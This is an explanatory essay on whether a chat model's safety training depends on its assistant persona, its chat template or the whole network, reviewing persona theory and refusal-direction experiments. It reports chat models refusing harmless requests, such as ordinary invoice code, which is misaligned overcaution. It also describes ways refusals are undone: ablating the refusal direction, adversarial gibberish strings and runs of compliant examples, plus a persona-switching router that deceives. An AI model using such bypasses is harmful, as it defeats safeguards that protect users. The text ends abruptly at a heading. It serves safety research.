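# How far a language model's safety depends on speaking as an assistant

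## What a base model, a chat template and an assistant persona are

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developers have trained to answer people as an assistant. The assistant has a name, says "I", and refuses some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Nearly all the training behind those refusals takes place in conversations where the model writes the assistant's side. The same model can also write a villain's speech, a computer program or the user's next message, and the safe behavior it learned as the assistant may or may not carry over to that writing.

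### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that really came next in a text get higher probability. For a text of tokens y₁ to y_T, training drives down the loss

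L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, using a very large collection of books, web pages, code and other documents. It can write in many voices but has none of its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants. A persona is any character that a model can write as, including the character's traits, knowledge and manner of speech.

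One of those personas can be a helpful assistant, even without further training. Developers can give a base model a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues mention an early version from 2021 that put fourteen sample conversations before the real one. The dialogue makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

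Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into a chat model. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning as typical methods. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied them in that order to a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They released the data for every stage, so their Think models, which reason at length before answering, are a convenient example.

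In supervised fine-tuning the model sees a request with a good reply and learns to imitate the reply, using the same next-token loss as before. DPO uses a request q with two replies, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Its loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|q)/π₀(y⁺|q) − log π(y⁻|q)/π₀(y⁻|q) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, β is a scaling constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model favors the preferred reply over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does. A safety pair could set a refusal against a compliant answer, but it need not. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred reply from a large model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one, for safety prompts as for all the others.

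In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training rewards the better ones. In the variant used to train Olmo 3, the model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from another language model. An older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, developers fit a separate reward model to people's rankings of answers, then train the chat model to score well with it. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

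The assistant learns its name and its safety behavior from different parts of the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model has 2,268,468 prompts. About 90,000 of them, or 4%, are safety prompts, and 290 are about the model's identity. DeepSeek R1, another company's model, wrote the replies to the safety prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples that mentioned other developers. Olmo 3 therefore learned to refuse largely from a different assistant's refusals. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mix of separate datasets in Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, whose roughly 940,000 examples include only a few hundred on identity. Tülu 3 sometimes generalized too far from those few hundred and said that Ai2 had made other developers' models.

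A model's safety may not all come from the data with that label. The reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Think covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. But when Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for longer on the 32-billion-parameter model, its score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. General chat may include some sensitive requests, and better reasoning may help a model recognize a harmful one, but the scores alone don't show which explains the increase.

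The term "base model" is also used less strictly now. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for later training. Comparing such a base model with its chat version therefore means comparing a model that has had some assistant training with one that has had more.

One technical choice in post-training matters a great deal for the question of voice. Developers normally compute the loss on the assistant's tokens only. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the usual practice, in the later stages as well as in fine-tuning. In the formula, each token's term gets a factor mₜ:

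L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with mₜ = 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and mₜ = 0 for the rest. The model still reads the user's words, but it gets no credit or penalty for predicting them. The practice is common and not universal. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual of a widely used training program, makes it the default for data that comes as pairs of prompt and completion. For data stored as whole conversations, it is a setting that the developer has to switch on.

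Post-training directly trains the model mostly on what the Assistant writes. The Assistant is the character whose replies the model produces. But the same weights produce all the model's text, so training that improves the Assistant's replies can also change how the model continues a novel or a user's message. Experiments are needed to determine how much.

### What the model receives

When a person types "What is 2 + 2?" and a chat model answers "2 + 2 = 4," the screen shows only those two messages. The model receives a longer sequence, because software first puts the conversation into a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that divides it into turns. OpenAI (2025) has published the chat template for its gpt-oss models under the name Harmony.

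The sequence begins with the system turn. A special token marks the start of the message, the word "system" gives the role, and another special token separates this header from the content. The content opens with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", followed by the date and some settings. A further token ends the turn. The user turn has the same structure, with the word "user" in the header and the question as the content. The input ends with the assistant header: an end-of-message token that closes the user's turn, then a start-of-message token and the word "assistant", which open the assistant's turn.

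The model then continues the sequence. It writes a short note, labelled as reasoning, that this is simple arithmetic. Next it opens a second assistant message, labelled as the final answer, and writes the answer. The model ends with a special token, which makes the software stop generating text. The software removes the markers and the reasoning and shows the person the one remaining line.

A chat model is still a program for continuing text, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses. If the software leaves out the assistant header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The software can also supply the first words of the reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues. Prefills have everyday uses, such as making sure that an answer starts in the right data format.

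Templates differ between models. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One, Zephyr, has role tokens for the user and the assistant. The other has only a pair of markers around each user message, and whatever follows the closing marker is the reply. This model has no token that means "assistant", but it still answers as an assistant.

### Four meanings of assistant framing

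Assistant framing is anything that presents a text as the Assistant's own speech. Researchers apply the idea to at least four different things, and an experiment can remove one and leave the others in place.

| Part of the framing | What it is | How an experiment can remove it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role marker | The tokens that open the assistant's turn | Leave out the chat template, or put the text in another turn | The name, the word "I", the character |
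| First-person voice | Wording such as "I can't help with that" | Reword the reply impersonally | The role marker, the name, the character |
| Name and self-description | A line such as "You are ChatGPT", or what the model has learned to say about itself | Give it another name or identity in the system turn | The role marker, the word "I" |
| Learned character | The traits that post-training gave the Assistant | Change the model's internal state, or train it further | The role marker and the whole prompt |

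An example from Hugging Face shows that the persona can vary separately from the chat template. The system turn describes Zephyr as a friendly chatbot who talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Zephyr replies in thick pirate dialect that people cannot eat helicopters. Its manner of speech has changed, but it still answers under the assistant's role token and is still inclined to correct a silly premise.

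OpenAI's template similarly separates the name from the role. The name is in a sentence in the system turn, and OpenAI tells developers who want a different identity to leave that sentence alone and put the new identity in a separate developer message. The word "assistant" in the header stays the same. This role marker evidently does not by itself determine how safe the text after it will be. OpenAI warns that it did not train the model's reasoning to the same safety standards as its final answers, although both are assistant messages.

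It is hard to remove one part without affecting the others. Removing a name from the system turn does not erase what a model learned about itself from identity examples in training. Removing the chat template takes away the role marker, but it also gives the model text in a format unlike its post-training data, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens make models perform drastically worse. If refusals drop in such a test, the model may have stopped speaking as the Assistant, or it may just be handling an unfamiliar format badly. A good experiment needs a way to distinguish these explanations, such as checking whether ordinary answers also get worse.

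The learned character is the hardest of the four to identify because it has no fixed place in the text. Marks and colleagues treat it as something like a character in a story that the model writes, and call this view the persona selection model. One question for the experiments is whether safety is really a property of that character.

### What counts as safety behavior

Safety behavior here means refusing a harmful request, redirecting it, or preferring harmless tasks when given a choice. A model redirects when, for example, it answers a question about making a poison with advice on storing chemicals safely. A preference for harmless tasks can show up even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model can lose one of these behaviors and keep another. If it lost its stock refusal phrase, it could still steer the conversation elsewhere, and a test that only searches for "I can't" would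 miss this.

Refusals are the easiest of the three to count, but the count can mislead. A base model that answers a dangerous question with three more questions has given no dangerous help, but it has not refused either. Chat models also refuse requests they should answer. Murray and colleagues built an automated search for such mistakes and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing an ordinary programming request, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". For four of the seven models they tested, all 75 prompts the search returned drew an unwarranted refusal, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these numbers are weak evidence of how often users meet them, but they show that surface features of a harmless prompt can trigger a refusal. A study of safety therefore needs harmless requests for comparison.

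### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Some experiments look inside the network instead of changing the text. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In real models this space has thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the method.

Suppose the activations for harmless requests average (1, 1) and those for harmful requests average (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). We can find how far any activation lies along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The harmless average scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the harmful average scores 6.4. The cutoff is the halfway point, 3.9. A new request at (3, 2) scores 3.4, which is below the cutoff,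 so it is classed as harmless. A weighted sum with a cutoff, which researchers fit to labeled examples, is called a linear probe.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding twice the direction above moves the new request from (3, 2) to (4.2, 3.6) and raises its score to 5.4, on the harmful side of the cutoff. If the model now refuses a request that it would otherwise have answered, the direction helps cause refusal. Researchers can also remove the direction, here by subtracting 3.4 times the direction, which leaves (0.96, −0.72) and a score of zero. Real chat models have a direction of this kind, called the refusal direction, that separates harmful from harmless requests. Other directions track character traits such as sycophancy.

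A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether changing the activations along a direction changes the model's behavior, but strong steering can also make its output incoherent. If the model stops refusing only because its output is incoherent, we learn little about what its safety depends on.

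## Three accounts of where trained safety resides

Three accounts could explain why a chat model refuses to say how to make a poison. In the character account, the refusal comes from the Assistant, the character whose reply the model is writing. In the format account, it is a learned response to the tokens that open the reply. In the whole-model account, it is one effect of a change that post-training made to everything the model writes. The accounts imply the same behavior in ordinary conversations, where the Assistant speaks and the usual tokens are present, but they differ on what happens when the speaker or the tokens change.

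The character account is the most developed of the three, and it began as a description of base models.

### From simulators to the Assistant

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a language model is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. On this view, the model itself is neither an agent nor a machine for answering questions. janus compared it to the laws of physics, which govern everyone who takes an exam but do not themselves pass or fail it. Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators* (2023), retells one of the essay's examples, in which a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The second time, the model was continuing a text about a very clever machine rather than one that just contained a question.

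Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea more carefully in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as playing a role, but warn that this suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance. A model instead maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A person playing the game commits to an object at the start, whereas a model only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. They conclude that "it is role-play all the way down," with no true voice behind the characters, so a user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot has brought out one more character.

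This analysis covers only base models. Post-training complicates it by heavily favoring one character. In Alexander's summary, a simulator that developers punish for simulating bad characters will start simulating good ones, until it simulates only the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant.

It is less clear how much of that character comes from the base model. In a discussion of *the void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that Marks and colleagues list among their predecessors, one commenter imagined a model with only two possible personas, a good one and a bad one. The commenter guessed that more writing about dangerous AI in the base training data might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits (two bits is a factor of four), but argued that post-training has a much stronger effect and would determine which persona the model adopted. Still, the base data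 does seem to affect the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI behavior to the base training data. The assistant behaved better when the descriptions were of well-behaved AI and worse when they were of badly behaved AI.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026 Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, turned these ideas into a theory of chat models. In their view, a base model learns a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence. When the model trains on reply y to input x, hypotheses that made y likely gain weight. In symbols, for a hypothesis h about the Assistant's character,

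P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

Suppose a base model assigns a 20% probability to the Assistant being careful and an 80% probability to it doing whatever it is told. The careful Assistant would refuse a certain harmful request 90% of the time, and the obedient one would refuse it 10% of the time. One training example with a refusal raises the probability of the careful Assistant to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%.

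The conversation is also evidence. If it already contains two replies in which the Assistant complied with requests like these, the same arithmetic lowers the probability of the careful Assistant back to 20%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a long run of compliant sample replies can undo a model's refusals. They don't think training literally works by this formula, and they think the claim that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

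On the character account, safety is a trait of the Assistant, like politeness, and it appears when the model writes as the Assistant. The chat template matters only because it makes the Assistant the likely speaker, which other text could also do. Other characters can also be safe on this account. For example, a model writing as a conscientious nurse should still refuse to help poison a patient.

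The best evidence for this view comes from models that learn a character's behavior from descriptions alone. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. If safety works like this, a model could learn it from a description of the Assistant, without any example refusals.

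There is also evidence that chat models expect the Assistant by default and move away from it gradually. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took text that a model had written in another role and measured how surprising each token was, as −log p, to the same model when it was set up as the Assistant. The surprise started well above the level for a matching prompt and fell as the text went on, as expected if the model is gathering evidence about who is speaking. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) accordingly now treats the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one fleeting role among many. However, these measurements concern only how a model recognizes a voice, and a model could recognize the Assistant's voice without its refusals depending on that voice.

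### Safety as a response to the format

The format account starts from the training data, where nearly every refusal comes directly after an assistant header, in reply to a user's message. The header and a harmful request are enough to predict how the reply should begin, so the model can get a low loss without representing what sort of character would refuse. In its strongest form, the account accepts that the model recognizes harm in any text and that the Assistant is a real character with a consistent tone, but holds that recognizing harm leads to refusal only after the tokens and at the positions where training linked the two.

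Chat models do have habits that look like this. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned correctly that the equation was true, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They suggest that the model was trying to reconcile contradictory beliefs about the Assistant, who is knowledgeable but also expects trick questions. A habit of starting such replies with "No" explains the same output more simply. Murray and colleagues found unwarranted refusals that followed words like "invoice", and these also look more like reflexes than a character's judgment.

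Comparisons of models' internal features also give the format account some support. Most features of a base model survive post-training. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which a small share of features were new, under 1% in work by Minder and colleagues (2025). The new features often relate to refusal, to questions about the model's emotions or to particular tokens in the chat template. One would expect this if safety depended on a few new connections to the format. It would also fit a modest extension of the Assistant's character, and Marks and colleagues say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

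A simple version of the format account fails, because the header does not always make the model speak as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a user message containing only a placeholder from a computer program. It responded with many lines of Python, as though the whole conversation were part of a script. The assistant header was in place, but the text around it looked like source code. Since the message asked for nothing harmful, the example does not show whether the header would still have triggered a refusal.

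### Safety as a property of the whole model

According to the whole-model account, post-training that makes the Assistant less likely to write dangerous instructions also makes any other character less likely to give them, because the same weights produce every character's words. The Assistant's voice is just the one developers happened to use in training. A villain in a story could still threaten people while the model avoided giving the villain dangerous instructions that work.

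Marks and colleagues report two results that suggest this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the Assistant's preferred outcome when it predicted a coin flip in the user's turn, and it avoided continuing dangerous instructions in plain text. One commenter on their post saw the coin flips as evidence that post-training gives the model an "authorial voice" that affects other characters besides the Assistant. The commenter had earlier compared this to a puppeteer moving animatronic characters on a stage, in *Goodbye, Shoggoth* (2024).

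*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a study of social chatbots, offers weaker support for the whole-model account. It compared characters that ran on the same model with the same tools and differed only in their persona descriptions. The characters gave the same core advice but varied in tone, humor and what they added to it. The whole-model account predicts this shared core, but the characters also shared a format, which might explain it instead. The study also notes that models tend to drift back towards the default Assistant in long conversations, so the shared core may have come from the Assistant.

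The main difficulty for the whole-model account is that chat models usually write like base models outside a conversation. Any change that post-training makes in all voices must therefore be fairly narrow, such as a lower chance of producing the most dangerous content.

### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant's character is an important part of what drives a chat model, but they leave open whether it is the whole explanation. They outline several possible views on whether all of a model's goal-directed behavior comes from the Assistant.

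One possibility is that the model is itself an agent and the Assistant is its mask. This agent is often pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly face. Colin Fraser, quoted in Willison (2025), writes: "Claude is fake. The Shoggoth is real." On this view, safety outside the Assistant's turn depends on what the hidden agent wants. If post-training gave it preferences like the Assistant's, it would act on them in any voice, but if it is only performing, safety could end whenever the performance stopped serving its purposes. Either result fits the view, so testing whether the model stays safe in other voices can hardly produce evidence against it. *Why do we assume there is a real shoggoth behind the LLM?* questions whether there is any evidence for a separate intelligence, as opposed to a substrate on which intelligent characters appear. Marks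 and colleagues also doubt the strong version of the view, since they see no sign of consistent goals in most of the text that chat models write outside conversations.

At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system, a neutral engine that runs a simulation with the Assistant as a character. In the strict form of this view, a chat model is still purely a predictor. When the Assistant isn't speaking, the text should be as safe as its apparent writer would make it. This is the same as the character account. A looser form allows post-training to make simple changes to the engine, such as adding a filter on all simulated content, and allows persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in other voices. Either change would make text safer whoever was speaking, without any hidden agent, so the looser form accepts the main claim of the whole-model account.

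Between these extremes, Marks and colleagues describe a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to write. They imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives people although neither persona is lying. Similarly, a model might withhold a dangerous recipe by switching to a persona who doesn't know it, which would look like ignorance instead of refusal. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude and to work poorly far from its training data, so it would offer little protection outside conversations. One commenter suggested training a probe on the Assistant's own lies and checking whether it also detects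 deception by switching personas.

The case for the Assistant as the main source of agency is that a base model can already simulate people who pursue goals, so adapting one of them is easier than building a new kind of agent. The argument is strongest if post-training teaches little that is new, but the evidence on that is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), whose models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their base training, but also Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

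Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the case. One commenter argued that it will gradually erase the distinction between the Assistant and the network. If so, it will no longer make sense to ask which of them the safety belongs to. Marks and colleagues wrote that the theory seemed to predict behavior no worse after developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, though this was an impression and not a measurement.

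### Inputs that make no sense as dialogue

Some inputs break a model's safety even though no person would find them persuasive. Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings of jumbled words and punctuation that made chat models comply with harmful requests. The search favors strings that make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying, whether or not they mean anything. This is hard to explain on the character account, because a careful Assistant has no reason to become less careful when a user types gibberish.

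Marks and colleagues reply that the string exploits a bug in the network and corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant. They compare this to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting the author drunk. In their explanation, the string first makes the reply open with agreement. The model then continues in the same spirit, because an Assistant who has agreed to help will probably go on helping. Only this second step follows from the theory. The first still needs explaining, and calling it a bug does little to explain why the string produces agreement.

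Commenters on the post suggested that the string might work as evidence after all, if the network treats it as a sign that the Assistant has changed, or that it might exploit interference between directions in the model's activations. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap slightly, which does no harm if the concepts never occur together. Suppose some obscure concept overlaps with the refusal direction by −0.1. At a strength of 1, the concept lowers the refusal score by only 0.1, but a string that raises its strength to 30 lowers the score by 3. In the earlier example, that would take the average harmful request from 6.4 to 3.4, below the cutoff of 3.9. The RLHF Book's *Shoggoths* recounts an older interpretation in its history of the meme. When certain rare tokens made models behave bizarrely, some people took this as a glimpse of what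 lies under the mask.

These explanations predict different effects on the rest of the model's behavior. If the string corrupts the whole rendering, the Assistant's accuracy and tone should suffer on harmless questions too. If it suggests a different character, both traits should shift towards that character. If it interferes only with refusal, neither should change. Marks and colleagues don't commit to any of these patterns, so for now their reply makes the theory consistent with the evidence, but the evidence doesn't support the theory.

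The same problem affects how they treat strange outputs in general. They imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have used the digits to send the reader a coded message. They would count only the coded message against their theory, because only then is the author doing something other than portraying the character. But almost any odd output can be explained afterwards as an author's mistake.

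A critic in the comments on Marks and colleagues' post objected that most of their evidence would have seemed to fit their account even if it had come out the other way. They mainly discussed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes more malicious in general. The critic argued that if the model had stayed benign, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. A co-author replied that the right comparison is with the same model before the training. If one programmer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious programmers write insecure code ten times as often as others, seeing such code raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1%, which is still low but ten times higher.

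The author was right about the comparison, but conceded part of the critic's point by saying that finding no rise would not have been strong evidence against the theory. The critic admitted that another result was harder to explain away, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering as though it were the nineteenth century, but still wanted to see surprising predictions made in advance.

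The theory does make such predictions about safety, provided that an experiment changes only the character or only the format. If changing the Assistant's character had no effect on refusals, the character account would be wrong about safety, even if it were right about tone.

### What each account predicts

The predictions are easiest to compare if a is the probability that the model is writing as the Assistant, s_A is how often the Assistant responds safely, and s_O is how often other characters do:

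P(safe) = a · s_A + (1 − a) · s_O

Suppose the assistant character responds safely 95% of the time (s_A) and a prompt lowers the probability that it is speaking (a) from 1 to 0.5. If other characters respond safely 20% of the time, the overall rate falls to 57.5%. If post-training has raised their rate to 90%, it falls only to 92.5%. A small fall might therefore mean that safety extends to other characters or that the prompt barely changed who was speaking, so an experiment has to check that the character changed. On the format account, a makes little difference, and the rate depends on whether the trained tokens are in place.

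The table gives each account in its pure form, although a real model could combine them.

| Test | Character account | Format account | Whole-model account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the chat template | Safety survives if the text still makes the Assistant the likely speaker | Safety falls sharply, even if the text names the Assistant as the speaker | Safety mostly survives, whatever the text looks like |
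| Assign another identity and keep the template | Safety follows the new character: it falls for a ruthless one and holds for a conscientious one | Little change, because the role tokens are the same | Little change, because all characters share the effect |
| Steer the activations away from the Assistant and keep the template | Refusals fall as the character fades, while the output is still coherent | Little change, unless steering also disrupts the response to the role tokens | Little change, unless steering damages the model generally |
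| Read the model's predictions on the user's turn | They reflect what the user would write, without the Assistant's preferences | They show no trained safety, because training did not cover these positions | They lean towards what the Assistant would prefer |

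## Refusal in base models and in the chat models made from them

If refusal is a trait of the Assistant, a base model might already refuse when it writes an assistant's part, because its training data include many examples of people turning down harmful requests. If refusal is a response to the chat format, it should appear only after post-training has taught the model that format. Several teams have compared base models with their chat versions and disagree on whether base models refuse at all. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they prompted the base models.

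### An assistant made from a prompt

The earliest evidence comes from a prompt that Anthropic researchers described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The prompt consists of fourteen fictional conversations, 4,600 words in total, which two of the researchers wrote before they had built any tests. The assistant in these conversations is polite, helpful and accurate, but none of them shows it refusing a dangerous request. Base models given this prompt still often avoided harmful behavior, which Askell and colleagues attribute to the "personality" that the prompt gave the AI.

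They also tested harmlessness with about fifty questions, each with a better and a worse response. The model did not write anything itself. Askell and colleagues computed which response it favored, scoring a response a to a query q as

log [ P(a|q) / P(a) ]

This measures how much the query raises the response's probability, so a long response doesn't score lower just for being long. Suppose a query raises the probability of the harmless response from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the probability of the harmful response from 0.001 to 0.002. The harmless response scores 2.3 and the harmful one 0.7, so the model favors the harmless response even though it is still less likely.

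With the prompt, larger models generally did better on these questions. They also wrote less toxic text than smaller models, although without the prompt they wrote more.

This is good evidence for the character account, at least in base models. Given text in which an assistant was polite and helpful, the models continued as though the same assistant would avoid harm. They also predate ChatGPT, so they could not have copied its refusals. But choosing between two ready-made responses is a weaker test than writing a refusal, and the test had only fifty questions.

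### How researchers find the refusal direction

Later studies looked inside the models, using a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the template tokens that follow the instruction, which include the assistant header. They then subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one at each layer and token position, to get one candidate direction for each pair. They tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, while changing as little else as possible.

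Removing the direction from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does in a chat model. The two sets of instructions differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, so the difference between their averages could reflect either. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger". Harm and refusal are hard to tell apart in a chat model, because it refuses nearly all harmful requests. The distinction matters more in a base model, which might recognize harm without refusing.

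### Base models with and without an assistant

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues looked for the chat models' refusal directions in the corresponding base models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, to measure how closely activations aligned with the refusal direction. In all four pairs of models they show, the base model's activations had high similarity to the direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones, much like the chat model's. They concluded that post-training repurposes a direction the base model already has.

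They also wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, because a base model given a question will probably continue with another question. In this experiment the base models received only the instruction and a line break. Nothing in the text suggested that anyone was about to answer, so there was no character to refuse. The result shows that base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests along this direction, but it is only weak evidence about whether they would refuse when speaking as an assistant.

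Three months later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) prompted base models to write as an assistant. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, they tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

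The prompts differed slightly for each model:

- Qwen received the same chat template as its chat version, including the role token for the assistant.
- Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when it received its chat version's template. Kissane and colleagues therefore added colons after the role names and changed the name of the answering role from "model" to "assistant".
- LLaMA received plain labels for the user and the assistant. Its chat version, Vicuna, normally also has an opening description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, which Kissane and colleagues left out so that the base model would not get too much help from the prompt.

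All three prompts still contained the word "assistant" just before the reply. One commenter on the post observed that assistants quite commonly refuse harmful instructions, so a good predictor of text should have them do so. Another replied that a base model would probably give a "henchman" fewer scruples. Nobody in the discussion reported replacing "assistant" with "henchman", but it would be a useful test. If the character account is right, the henchman should refuse less often, even with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

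One of the authors reported a similar comparison on Pythia 12B, an open base model with public training data. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had plain user and assistant labels, and all of them when the prompt also included Vicuna's description of a helpful, polite AI assistant. The model's weights were the same both times, so the added description caused the difference. However, many of the refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning that the model says it doesn't understand the request or isn't able to help. The author gave no refusal rate for harmless requests under this prompt, so the model may just have become unhelpful in general.

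These percentages also depend on how refusals were scored. Kissane and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it started with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals that are worded differently, and nearly all the phrases they counted are typical of someone speaking as an assistant. They warn that small edits to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes, and advise against relying on the exact rates.

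### Moving the direction from a chat model to its base model

Kissane and colleagues then extracted refusal directions from the base and chat versions of each model and applied them to the base version. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and could also make them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism already present in these two models.

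This goes further than the appendix by Arditi and colleagues, because it shows that the direction affects what the base model writes. When researchers push the base model's activations along the chat model's direction, it produces refusals, even though it never had the chat model's training. It must already be able to turn that internal state into a written refusal, at least when the prompt asks for an assistant's reply.

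LLaMA 1 was the exception. Adding the refusal direction still produced refusals, but removing it from the base model did not stop them. Removing Vicuna's own direction stopped Vicuna's refusals, but removing the base model's direction from Vicuna did not. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. With LLaMA's own direction added, many refusals were of the incompetent kind. For this pair, post-training seems to have created a new refusal mechanism.

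### Chatbot text in the training data

The age of the models may explain this difference. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, when its replies had already spread across the web. A base model trained on those replies could have learned from them to refuse. The web text in LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Commenters pointed out that newer base models differ in other ways too. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its training data. Qwen 2's developers trained it partly on instruction data and on text written by earlier Qwen models, and one commenter suspected that the same was true of its predecessor, Qwen 1.5. Olmo 3's base training ended with instruction data. Such a model may refuse because its base training already included some assistant training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) deliberately included this kind of training by adding reflections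 on safety to a base model's training text, which reduced the success rate of attacks from 9.89% to 2.92% in one version and 1.01% in another.

Chatbot text cannot be the whole explanation, though. LLaMA 1 refused about half the harmful requests, and Pythia refused some, although neither should have seen much text from ChatGPT. A model can apparently learn from ordinary writing that assistants, employees and officials sometimes say no. The newer data may have added the style of a modern chatbot's refusal and an internal mechanism closer to the chat model's. This is a guess, because the main comparison includes only one older pair. Kissane and colleagues note that LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which sometimes repeats its instruction, and that this could account for its odd results.

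### Newer pairs

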